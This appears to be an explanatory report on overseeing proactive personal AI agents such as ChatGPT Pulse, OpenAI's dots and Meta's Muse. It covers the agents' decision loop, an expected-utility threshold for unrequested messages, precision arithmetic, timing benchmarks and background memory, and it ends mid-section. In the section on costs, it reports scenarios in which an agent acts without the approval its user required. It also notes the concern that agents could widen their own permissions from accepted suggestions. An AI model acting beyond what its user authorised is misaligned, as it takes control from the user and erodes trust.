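# Overseeing personal AI agents that contact and influence users without being asked

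## What proactive personal agents are and how they work

A proactive personal agent is an AI assistant that decides when to contact its user or to act, without a request for that particular message or action. It runs on a large language model, usually has access to the user's email, calendar and other accounts, and keeps a memory across conversations. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which responds only when prompted, it keeps working after the user closes the app and may send a reminder, suggestion or warning, or make a booking. Each unrequested message or action is an *intervention*, and the company that builds or runs the agent is its *provider*.

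The user and times in this example are fictional, but the agents' interventions are examples from the launches of real products. A woman who subscribes to ChatGPT has a "dot", OpenAI's name for its agents. At eight, the dot tells her which of the messages that arrived overnight are urgent, an example from 杨's (2026) launch report, *OpenAI 发布 dots 智能助理*. At ten, it writes that her internet bill has gone up unexpectedly and that it is looking for a better deal. At lunchtime, it tells her that the television she bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It has already checked the shop's price-match policy and will start a refund request once she approves. At four, it spots a scheduling conflict in the volunteer event she is organising and offers to help rearrange the shifts. The last three examples come from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. If she used Meta's rival agent,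 Muse, it might send her a grocery list that evening, built from a recipe video she had saved on Instagram, an example in Meta's *Introducing Muse*.

She may well be glad to get all of these messages, but she didn't ask for any of them. To send each one, the agent had to read something of hers and judge that now was a good time to bring it up.

### The difference between speaking first and deciding

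Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the research, give a definition precise enough to apply to a product. They judge every action against what the user has already specified, either in a current request or in a rule set earlier. An action is proactive when four conditions hold:

- The system introduces something that the specification did not entail: an opportunity to help, a moment to speak, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to an outside action.
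- It had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply finishing the task it had.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the likely consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a shared task.

A timer fails the first condition. It goes off unprompted, but it decides nothing because the user set the time and message in advance. Many of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks fail the condition for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August 2026 to set a task to start whenever a new Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, but the user still picks the trigger and writes the instruction.

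Whether an action counts as proactive, though, depends on how the user worded the instruction. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the internet bill example as a standing assignment, in which the user tells the dot to watch the bill, and the dot flags the increase and looks for something cheaper. Under the survey's definition, the warning is then not proactive, because the user asked for it, but the search for a cheaper deal is, unless the assignment covered that too. In OpenAI's own version, the dot catches the increase without being asked, so both actions are proactive. An auditor therefore needs both the message and the user's earlier requests to tell whether the message was proactive.

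Neither long-term memory nor autonomy is part of the definition, though people often associate both with these agents. An agent can warn of an immediate hazard without remembering anything, and a system that searches years of history only when told to is still reactive. Similarly, an agent can volunteer advice without ever acting, and carrying out a long explicit request entirely alone does not make an agent proactive.

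The fourth condition, that the user must benefit, makes sense for Tang and colleagues because they are defining a *service*, but it is poorly suited to oversight. A regulator who copied it would exclude the worst cases, such as messages designed purely to sell something. The working definition here therefore drops it. Oversight should examine whether a proactive agent's interventions serve the user, but the answer should not determine whether the agent counts as proactive. The second condition has a smaller side effect. It excludes alerts that a protocol requires the system to send, because the system cannot choose to stay silent.

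### The working loop

The same survey models a proactive agent as making decisions without directly observing the most important facts: what the user wants, whether she needs help and how busy she is. The agent estimates the probabilities of these things and revises its estimates as evidence comes in. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Tang and colleagues use it for analysis and do not assume that existing products compute it. In practice, the agent works in six steps: it observes, retrieves memory, decides whether to speak, composes a message, delivers it, and learns from the user's reaction. An overseer can intervene at every step, but has much more influence at some than at others.

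The agent first observes whatever the user has connected. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that Dots review connected apps between conversations. Most events call for no help, so the system has to pick out *decision points*, the moments when it either intervenes or stays silent. At this step, it can miss an event or count one twice. Overseers can control this step through access permissions, which are easy to check. An agent cannot base a message on mail it has no permission to read. Muse, for instance, lets people choose whether it may only read their email or also send it.

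Next it retrieves memory. ChatGPT Pulse, OpenAI's first product of this kind, ran only if the user had switched on both saved memories and the use of past chats, according to its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*. The agent uses memory to estimate what the user needs, so a wrong or outdated memory distorts the estimate. OpenAI warned Pulse users that they might get tips for a project they had already finished. Tang and colleagues add a less obvious error, attaching a memory to the wrong person. They recommend storing each memory with its origin, the confidence in it, how long to keep it and the user's right to delete it, all of which an overseer can demand.

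Then comes the decision whether to speak. The survey describes each possible action as a triple,

$$a_t = (m_t, z_t, \ell_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the mode (stay silent, ask, assist or act), $z_t$ is the content and $\ell_t$ is the channel and explanation. Asking seeks a goal, a preference or permission. Assisting means offering something that the user can reject, such as a draft. Acting changes the world outside the conversation. Silence is not a final refusal, since the agent can keep watching and speak later.

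Providers can build this gate in several ways, which they often combine. They can write rules or prompts, train a model on labelled examples to predict whether a person needs help, have the system simulate what would follow from each option, or train it to maximise some measured return over time. An overseer should ask which of these a provider uses, because the method determines what to examine. The overseer can read the threshold in a written rule, but has to know what a trained gate learned from. Tang and colleagues point out that a system learns what to say but not when to keep quiet if its training never included silence as an option.

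This is probably the step where oversight matters most, and it is also the hardest to observe. Users can complain about a needless message, or *false alarm*. But when the agent fails to give a warning it should have given, there is no record unless the provider logs when the agent decides to stay silent.

Fourth, the agent composes the message, choosing which facts to include, which options to list and what tone to use. A good suggestion at a bad moment can do more harm than good, so the survey recommends measuring quality twice, once at moments the evaluators fix, which tests the writing, and once at moments the system picks, which tests the writing and timing together. This step is comparatively easy to oversee because messages are text that anyone can sample. Pulse also ran its topics through safety checks before showing them.

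Current products put most of their visible controls at delivery, the last point at which anyone can stop an intervention before it takes effect. Muse runs beside a separate program that Meta calls the Sentinel, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, along with custom rules that the user can set. Southern reported that the research dots do unprompted is read-only. These controls govern actions far more than words, so a dot that needs consent to spend money may still send a message recommending a purchase.

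Finally the agent learns from the reaction. The survey's treatment of this step contains its most useful idea for an overseer, which is to keep two records apart. One is the belief $b_t$ about the user's hidden state $s$. After an action $a_t$ the agent sees a reaction $f_t$ and makes a new observation, and it updates the belief in two stages. It first works out where the user is likely to stand now:

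$$\hat{b}(s') = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \to s' \mid a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

Then it reweights each possibility by how well that possibility explains what the agent has just seen:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto L(s')\, \hat{b}(s').$$

Here $\Pr(s \to s' \mid a_t)$ is the probability that the user's situation moves from $s$ to $s'$ after the action, and $L(s')$ is the probability of seeing that reaction and observation if $s'$ is the truth. The other record is a ledger of permissions, $\bar{\kappa}_t$, which lists what the user has authorised, for which purpose and until when. It follows a rule of its own:

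$$\bar{\kappa}_{t+1} = K(\bar{\kappa}_t, a_t, f_t^{\mathrm{perm}}).$$

Only $f_t^{\mathrm{perm}}$, a verified event in which the user grants, changes or withdraws consent, can alter the ledger. If the woman with the television accepts five refund requests in a row, the agent may conclude that she likes refund requests, but not that it can file the sixth without asking. An overseer can test this by accepting many suggestions on a trial account and watching whether the agent's powers grow.

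The agent also learns from inherently incomplete feedback. It sees how people respond when it speaks, but when it stays silent it never finds out whether they wanted help. If the provider rewards acceptance, the agent gradually shifts towards offering help when people readily accept, and it may overlook people who would have benefited more. Tang and colleagues argue that providers should interpret acceptance, engagement and trust as evidence, and not automatically set the system to maximise them. The key question for a provider is which metric it optimises the agent for.

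### Nudges, persuasive technology and health prompts

Designers tried to influence people at well-chosen moments long before language models existed, and discussions of these agents often use three terms from that earlier work.

A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or greatly changing what it costs. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension by default while leaving them free to opt out. An agent that lists one flight first is nudging the user, even if it lists all the others below.

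B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford, gave the name *persuasive technology* to interactive computer systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. His definition depends on the designer's intention and excludes coercion and deception. It covers a fitness app built to get people to run more, but not a spreadsheet that happens to change how someone budgets.

A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a health programme that uses data about a person's current state to decide when and how to offer support. Its designers set the decision points and possible messages in advance, and a rule chooses among them. For example, the rule might prompt a walk only if the person has been sitting for an hour and is not driving. Tang and colleagues class such programmes as a special case of proactive service, provided that the rule responds to context. A general-purpose agent has no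 fixed set of messages, which makes it more flexible and much harder to test.

### Early agents and the Office Assistant

Software that offers help unasked is an idea more than thirty years old. In 1994 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which described programs that learned to sort mail or schedule meetings by watching their users do it. Users set two confidence thresholds, an early form of what product settings now call approval rules. Above the "tell-me" level the agent made a suggestion, and above the higher "do-me" level it acted alone. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft had begun the Lumière project in 1993. It used a probabilistic model to infer from a person's actions and typed questions whether they needed help, and with what. Lumière led to the Office Assistant in Office 97, whose paperclip character became known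 as Clippy, but Microsoft shipped only part of the research. The Assistant used the probabilistic method to interpret typed questions, but a simpler set of rules decided when the character popped up with tips, and the product kept no lasting profile of the user. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it in Office 2007. This history supports the conclusion that users disliked interruptions from a system with crude rules and no memory of them. People often cite Clippy as proof that nobody wants unrequested help, and Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) brought it up again when Pulse appeared, but the product never tested the inference that Lumière's researchers had designed to decide when to interrupt.

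### The products of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse in preview to Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. Every night it reviewed the user's saved memories, past chats and feedback, and in the morning it delivered a set of cards with content such as follow-ups on familiar topics, dinner ideas, or next steps towards a goal like a triathlon. If the user connected a calendar, it could also draft a meeting agenda or remind them to buy a birthday present, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). A sample card reproduced by Platformer, a technology newsletter, gave a user called Aleks a guide to Heathrow and some dinner ideas for an upcoming trip. Users could steer the next day's topics, rate cards with a thumbs up or down, and turn Pulse off.

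OpenAI's case for Pulse was that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask. Fidji Simo, then the company's head of applications, argued that proactive help would give everyone the kind of support that only the wealthiest had been able to afford. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, she promised that users would always stay in control. The point about what people know to ask is reasonable and identifies a real benefit, but a person who did not know to ask for something is often badly placed to judge whether the help they get is any good.

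Google followed in December 2025 with CC, an experimental agent from its Labs division. CC reads the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Drive and emails a briefing called "Your Day Ahead" each morning, covering appointments, bills and other things that need attention. Users can reply to correct CC or give it tasks. Google first offered CC to adults in the United States and Canada through a waiting list, with priority for paying subscribers.

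Pulse and CC are proactive only in choosing topics. The provider fixed delivery at once a day, in the morning, which removes most of the risk of interrupting someone at the wrong moment and limits how often they contact users. The agents of 2026 no longer have either protection.

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. It is free for most uses, with subscriptions for people who want more, and works through its own app or WhatsApp. Muse plans towards goals the user has shared, keeps working in the background and contacts the user when something changes. It also makes unrequested suggestions based on what it remembers, including details the user mentioned only once. For example, it can propose a menu for a dinner party and recall the guests' dietary restrictions. Those guests are *bystanders*, people who don't use an agent but whose data it holds. Muse checks with the user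 before it sends an email or buys anything, and Meta promises a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reported that the app topped the download charts in its early days. This suggests that unrequested messages from an AI have moved beyond small trials, although downloads don't measure how many people run the agent every day.

OpenAI responded with dots on 29 September 2026. *Introducing dots* presents them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own computer in the cloud and works across the apps its user connects; at launch each user could have one. The user gives a dot goals and sets boundaries on what it may do alone, and it reaches out when it needs attention or more detail, as Fried described it. At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, from $100 a month, while companies could get dots through business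 plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that access was limited because the feature uses a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. The demand for computing power suggests a pressure on every provider of such agents, since an agent that watches all day and rightly says nothing still costs money but gives the user nothing to see.

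On 2 December 2026, after a November test with selected subscribers, OpenAI opened dots to the much cheaper Plus plan worldwide at no extra charge. It also extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and made them available by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Employees may therefore encounter the agent without having chosen the product. Plus and Pro subscribers in the US can approve a dot's purchases through a feature called Wallet. Keverenge reported that OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that users can copy them into conversations. Other people in those conversations would then also be dealing with the agent, whether or not they had agreed to it.

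### The overseer's tasks

Someone who has to set rules for an agent like these, or judge whether it is acceptable, has eight jobs, and each is easier once the ones before it are done:

1. Decide when an unrequested message is justified.
2. Control what the agent remembers and learns about the user and about bystanders.
3. Test whether its messages help.
4. Check for manipulation and for conflicts of interest.
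5. Find the laws that apply.
6. Set limits on timing, frequency, topics and actions.
7. Make sure the user can learn why a message came and who benefits from it.
8. Audit the agent once it is in use.

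## Deciding when an unrequested message is justified

An agent has to decide whether to send a message before it knows whether the user needs it. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gave a rule for this decision that researchers still build on. He illustrated it with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar with its best guess filled in.

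### The expected-utility rule

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the need or doesn't, and the agent either acts or stays silent. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability of the need given the evidence, the expected utilities of acting and of staying silent are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, need}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, no need}),$$

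$$EU(\text{silent}) = p\,u(\text{silent, need}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{silent, no need}).$$

The agent should act only if the first is larger. Let $B$ be the benefit of a needed message, meaning how much better off it leaves the user than silence would. Let $C$ be the cost of an unneeded one, again compared with silence. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $pB - (1-p)C$, which is positive exactly when

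$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose the woman whose new television fell in price puts the benefit of a needed message ($B$) at 4 and the harm of a useless one ($C$) at 1. The agent should send a message if the probability that she needs it is above 1/(4+1), or 0.2. If she is in a meeting and $C$ is 6, the threshold rises to 6/(4+6), or 0.6. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of $B$ to $C$ matters. At a threshold of 0.2, she would accept up to four useless messages for every useful one. At 0.6, she would accept up to two useless messages for every three useful ones. Both $B$ and $C$ measure value to her. A provider that added its own commission to $B$ would lower the threshold, a problem covered in the later section on conflicts of interest.

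Keeping $B$ at 4 during the meeting overstates the benefit of a needed message. A buzzing phone disturbs the meeting even when the message is useful, so the harm of the interruption should be subtracted from the benefit too. If the news about the television is worth 5 before that subtraction, an interruption with a harm of 1 leaves $B=4$ and $C=1$, as before. If the harm is 6, even a needed message is a net loss, and the agent should wait until the meeting ends, however sure it is that the message is needed. An overseer should check that the provider has counted the interruption in both $B$ and $C$.

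The same arithmetic applies to LookOut's middle option, asking first. For example, filing the refund request without asking might bring a benefit of 4 if she wants it and a harm of 6 if she doesn't, while asking might bring a benefit of 3 or a harm of 1. Asking is then better than silence once $p$ passes 1/(3+1), or 0.25. Compared with asking, filing adds 1 unit of benefit if she wants the request filed and 5 units of harm if she doesn't, so it is better only when $p > 5(1-p)$, or $p$ is above about 0.83, and even then the agent needs her permission to file.

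Horvitz also recommended limiting the disruption from wrong guesses. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited, longer if she seemed likely to want help, and then withdrew with an apologetic gesture. Anything that makes a useless message easier to ignore lowers $C$ and therefore the threshold. A provider can therefore justify more suggestions in a list that the user opens when she likes than in notifications on her phone.

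### Why an accurate agent can still send mostly useless messages

People need help at only a few of the moments when an agent might offer it. Suppose an agent has 40 decision points a day and the user needs something at 5% of them, which is two. The agent detects 80% of needs and raises a false alarm at 10% of the other 38 moments. On an average day it sends 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 useful messages and 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 useless ones, so only about 30% of its messages are useful. This share is the agent's *precision*. If need arises at a share $r$ of decision points, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

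$$\text{precision} = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}.$$

A precision of 30% is above the threshold of 0.2. At $B=4$ and $C=1$, the user gains 1.6 × 4 − 3.8 × 1 = 2.6 units a day from the messages. The same precision is below the threshold of 0.6 for meetings, and she would lose 16.4 units a day if all the messages arrived during them.

Detecting more of the user's needs would barely raise the agent's precision, the share of its messages that meet a real need. Even if the agent detected every need, its precision would rise only to about 34%. To reach 60% without improving detection, the provider would have to cut false alarms from 10% to about 2.8% of the moments when the user needs nothing.

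The number of decision points matters just as much. An agent that checks once a minute for 16 waking hours has 960 of them. If the user still has only two needs a day, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 96 useless messages, and the provider would have to cut the rate to 0.4% to keep them at 3.8. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a released desktop demo that checks even more often, every 15 seconds by default. An overseer can therefore learn very little from a false-alarm rate unless the provider also states the number of decision points.

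Training data can make need seem more common than it is. The version of LookOut that Horvitz described in 1999 initially learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and few inboxes have such a high share. Suppose a model trained on an evenly split set gives an 80% probability of need. This means the evidence favours need by four to one. If need arises at only 5% of moments, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 19, and the evidence raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The agent would speak confidently when the true probability was below even the lower threshold. Providers have to correct for this, and an overseer can ask them to show how.

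Horvitz's rule applies to each message separately. Average precision below the threshold proves that some messages should not have been sent, but an average above it does not prove that every message was justified, because a few very reliable reminders can offset poor suggestions. Overseers should therefore ask for precision by type of message and by situation.

### A specification an overseer can demand

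Health researchers have had to specify such decisions in enough detail to run trials, and their format transfers well to personal agents. Nahum-Shani and colleagues divided a just-in-time adaptive intervention into six parts. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates them with MARS, a study of people trying to stop smoking. The middle column below gives the paper's examples, and the last column adapts each part to a personal agent.

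| Part | In the smoking study | What an agent's provider should state |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Every two hours while the person is awake | How often the agent checks, or which events make it check |
| Tailoring variables | Self-reported stress | Which data the decision uses, and how the agent obtains them |
| Intervention options | A low-effort coping strategy, a more demanding one, or no prompt | Each type of message or action, including silence and delay |
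| Decision rules | If-then statements linking the person's state to an option | The threshold for each type of message, and who can change it |
| Proximal outcome | Use of a coping strategy in the past hour | What the message should change within hours or days |
| Long-term outcome | Seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12 | Which of the user's own goals that change should serve |

Only an experiment can show whether messages achieve their proximal outcome, and a later section covers these experiments. Specifying the outcome comes first because nobody can test an agent against an outcome its provider never named.

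Even health researchers do not always report how often their programmes decide whether to intervene. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, found 11 programmes that decided every minute, 5 that decided at intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and 11 that decided between several times a day and once a day. For another 21, the interval seemed short but the researchers had not clearly stated it, so nobody can do the base-rate calculation for those programmes.

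How the agent obtains its tailoring variables deserves its own entry, as in the version of the framework that *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions* uses. A person's own report that she is stressed is different evidence from software's inference of stress from her typing.

A personal agent also needs a rule for when to stay silent. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* lists when to abstain among the decisions that designers must make, but designers don't always include that option. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* describes a programme for people with type 2 diabetes in which short questionnaires asked participants about their current state, and if-then rules picked a text to match the answers. If the answers gave no reason for a particular text, or the person had skipped the questionnaire,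 the system sent one from a general set. That may be reasonable for volunteers in a health programme, but a personal agent with the same default would message users even when it had no evidence for doing so. An overseer should look for this kind of default.

The provider of a general-purpose agent can divide its messages into types, such as price alerts, scheduling conflicts and health suggestions, and report detection and false-alarm rates for each, even without a fixed set of messages or a written rule. These rates are enough to check the agent against a threshold, although they only describe its past behavior and don't specify how it must behave, as an if-then rule would.

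### Receptivity

A person may need a message at a moment when she can't use it. *Receptivity* is how able and willing someone is to take in and use a message at a given moment. In Horvitz's terms, need determines $p$, while receptivity changes $B$ and $C$. For example, a driver in heavy traffic gains little from a useful message she can't read, and the distraction is more dangerous than usual.

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes health programmes that use wearable sensors to infer when a person is at risk, receptive to change, or both. Good decision rules are hard to design, it notes, so researchers increasingly have algorithms tune them. Sensor data can inform the decision to send a message but not settle it. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*, cite an earlier model that used heart, breathing and movement data to judge whether people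 were available for a prompt and was right a little over 74% of the time. Someone who is available may still not be willing to receive a prompt. An agent that works from email and a calendar has weaker evidence, because a calendar shows that a meeting is on but not whether the user is presenting or waiting for it to end.

An agent can often wait until the user is receptive, and people seem to value this highly. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 30 students and professionals written scenarios about an assistant. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted help in 97.8% of cases when the agent worked while they were inactive, even though the result would need correcting the next morning. When immediate help conflicted with nothing and would take only ten minutes to review, 64.4% still preferred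 the delayed version. The participants already knew AI agents well and were responding to imagined situations, so the exact percentages may not carry over to daily life. But the gap between 27% and 98% is large enough that an overseer should expect an agent to be able to delay its help, and should ask how often it does.

### How well agents judge the moment

Every test of timing must label the moments when the user needed help. Researchers have done this in very different ways, and a test's results mean little unless the reader knows which method was used.

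One way to decide when an unrequested message is justified is to study when people ask for help. For the benchmark *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) captured the screens of volunteers, mostly students, once a second during more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use. Several of the researchers also worked on the survey of proactive service agents. The recordings contain 28,528 events, and the researchers treated the roughly 25% in which the person used an AI chatbot as moments of need. Models then had to use the preceding five minutes of activity to predict whether a given moment was one of need. The researchers made the test hard by choosing no-need moments that closely resembled moments of need.

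DeepSeek-V3.2, the most accurate model without extra training, was right 64.4% of the time. It caught 81.1% of the moments of need, with a precision of 60.8%. These figures imply that half of the test moments were moments of need and that the model raised false alarms at about 52% of the rest. With the same error rates, about 7.5% of its messages would be useful if need arose at 5% of decision points. The real figure would probably be higher, since ordinary idle moments are easier to recognise than moments that only resemble need. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini spoke almost every time. It caught 96.2% of the moments of need with a precision of 52.7%, compared with 50% for a model that always spoke.

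These were mostly small or older models, and training made a large difference. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while training it on the same number of examples written by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. A provider that trains its agent on invented users should have to show that the agent works on real ones.

The label in ProAgentBench leaves out every need that the person met some other way, such as by searching the web or asking a colleague, and every need she never noticed. The second omission is serious because OpenAI's main argument for proactive help was that people don't know what to ask for. A message about the television's price drop would count as a false alarm, since its owner didn't know to ask about it. The label can also count an unwelcome message as justified, because a person who opens a chatbot may not have wanted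 an interruption a minute earlier.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent needs a language model to decide when to speak. They compared nine methods on a different desktop benchmark, annotated with which suggestions would be acceptable at each moment. The best method was a small model that represents the user's activity as a graph linking events to files, apps and web pages. Given one moment that required a suggestion and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model and 50% for guessing. It also decided in about 11 milliseconds, four to seven times faster than the two language models that gave a direct yes-or-no score. So a language model isn't necessary for this step, although the ones tested as triggers were small (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and a much larger one might do better.

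Two details of this study matter more for oversight than the ranking. First, about 24% of moments were annotated as requiring a suggestion, about 14% as requiring silence, and about 37% as allowing either silence or some suggestion, so whether a user needs a suggestion often has no yes-or-no answer. Second, the graph model's scores were poor as probabilities. They differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.33 on average, and the language models' scores differed by about 0.6. Horvitz's rule compares a probability with a threshold, so a provider that uses such scores directly in the rule will get wrong answers even if the model ranks moments well.

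Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *ProAgent*, an agent for smart glasses and a phone that is unrelated to ProAgentBench. Twenty volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities, then watched their recordings and marked the periods when help would have been acceptable. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than that of the systems it was compared with. When the same volunteers rated its suggestions, more than 85% agreed that the timing was appropriate and the rest were neutral. Three quarters found the help useful, and the same share said it wasn't intrusive.

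These ratings are encouraging but probably too favorable. The system generated its help from the recordings, so the volunteers were rating messages that had not interrupted them. Yang and colleagues also report that some people did not mark a need for a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, yet found the reminder acceptable once they saw it. They may have overlooked a real need, or almost any sensible suggestion may look fine in hindsight, and it is unclear from the study which explanation is right. Relying on a single score can also be misleading. Removing the component that held back repetitive messages nearly doubled the number of reminders but hardly changed the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of needs detected.

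Studying people's reactions to messages as they arrive avoids the problem of hindsight. Pu and colleagues tested smart glasses that apply a version of Horvitz's rule. The system estimates how important and relevant a message is, then subtracts how much it would disturb the wearer's thoughts. It sends messages with a high net value at once, holds middling ones for later and discards the rest. Twelve researchers and engineers did tasks such as packing for a trip, half of them with this system and half with a language model instructed to avoid needless interruptions.

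Using the cost-benefit rule, the glasses delivered 130 messages immediately, and wearers responded positively to 32 of them (24.6%). The language model sent 332 and got 31 positive responses (9.3%). The rule produced about as many welcome messages with some 200 fewer interruptions. If a positive response marks a need, only the rule's precision exceeds the 0.2 threshold from the television example. Wearers also reported less frustration with the rule, 2.32 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale, but this was the only significant difference among ten questions, and one such result could easily arise by chance. They didn't rate the timing as significantly better. The researchers didn't define in advance which messages people needed, so the study can't show how many useful ones the rule suppressed.

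In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and learns from each user's reactions when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct intervention, a thumbs-down or an unread dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 score based on these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, Coco scored zero with six of the ten users because it made no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later received some that they did.

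Learning from each user is a plausible cause of the improvement, but Shao and colleagues describe no comparison group, and users may also have changed how they worked or rated suggestions. The counts leave out suggestions that users opened but didn't rate. They also leave out needs that users never put into words, as the researchers acknowledge.

In a separate test with simulated users, the same training method raised one model's detection rate from 17% to 49% and its false-alarm rate from about 5% to 25%. Precision, the share of messages sent that were needed, rose slightly on that test. But if a message were needed at only 5% of moments, precision would fall from about 16% to 9% at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A provider could therefore honestly report a better timing score for an agent that would send a larger share of useless messages in daily use.

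Large recent models also have trouble waiting. Oh and colleagues ran nine models through ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, and measured whether the agent put urgent work first and deferred work that competed with it. Claude Opus 5 did so 51.7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 20% of the time. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main runs, but large gaps remained when they turned it on for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because simulated users supplied the feedback, the results are better evidence of whether agents follow a sensible scheduling principle than of whether real people would be happy with the outcome.

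### Can anyone put numbers on these costs?

A critic could accept the algebra but still call the rule useless, because no user can assign a value of 4 to a needed message and −1 to a useless one. Inferring these values from users' reactions instead is unreliable, because people dismiss good messages when they are busy. Shao and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns only from its own messages can gradually stop sending them, because sending fewer brings fewer rejections. Partly for this reason, they had Coco search its records for missed needs.

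Some harms don't show up in the reaction to any single message. In the scenarios that Oh and colleagues wrote, some participants read about an agent that respected the user's wishes, then acted without the approval she had told it to get, then behaved well again. They rated the final intervention 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, but their trust, which had started at 4.43, only recovered to 3.43. A provider that looked only at the last reaction would miss this loss of trust.

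The critic is right about reactions, but the rule requires less information than the critic assumes. It depends only on the ratio of a useful message's benefit to a useless one's harm, which users can estimate by saying how many useless messages they would accept to get one useful one. If the answer is $n$, the threshold is $1/(n+1)$. A rough answer can be enough. The agent that sends 1.6 useful and 3.8 useless messages a day is worth having if users would accept more than about 2.4 useless messages for each useful one, so the overseer only has to find out whether most users would. At a 5% chance of need, a message is justified only if its benefit is at least 19 times the harm of a false alarm, and an overseer can rule that out for a restaurant tip without a survey.

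Any agent that sometimes messages the user and sometimes stays silent trades useless messages against missed needs, even if its designer never states how bad each error is. If the agent sends a message when the estimated probability of need passes 0.5, the threshold Liu and colleagues set, and the estimate is accurate, the designer has treated the two errors as equally bad. The provider should have to state how bad a useless message is relative to a missed need, and defend that ratio for each type of message. Reactions can then serve as evidence about whether the user had the need, preferably alongside brief questions at random moments, including moments when the agent stayed silent.

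The objection still applies to rare, serious warnings. If an agent might notice that two of the user's medicines interact dangerously, the benefit of a warning could be a thousand times the harm of a false alarm, which would justify speaking at a probability of about 0.001. Neither the user nor the provider will see enough of these events to learn the right threshold from experience, so someone has to set it by judgement, ideally with medical advice. At such a low threshold, nearly all the warnings could be false, and users who get too many false alarms start to ignore the agent or switch it off, which ProAgentBench calls alert fatigue. The tenth false alarm of the day then does more harm than the first, because it makes the user less likely to read the eleventh message. Horvitz's formula treats each message in isolation, so a provider that applies it also needs to limit the total number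 of messages.

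## Controlling what the agent remembers and learns about the user

An agent's estimate of whether a user needs a message depends largely on what it remembers about her. An overseer should keep the agent's memory of facts about the user separate from its notes on how she reacts. Facts such as an upcoming trip determine what the agent can bring up, while notes such as the hour at which she tends to say yes can make a message more effective whether or not it serves her.

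### How an agent builds memory in the background

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that she was travelling to Singapore in July, it saved the fact for later chats. The notes went out of date, and they left out most of what people didn't think to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the company replaced them. In April 2025 it added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through a user's past conversations and picks out what to remember, including things she mentioned only in passing. At first this supplemented the saved notes. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving paying subscribers in the United States to a memory system built on a newer version of dreaming, with free users and other countries to follow.

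Dreaming also rewrites old memories. Once the trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near her home. This should reduce the stale suggestions that OpenAI warned Pulse users about. But it makes auditing harder, because a memory may have changed since the agent acted on it. An overseer should require the provider to keep dated versions of each memory.

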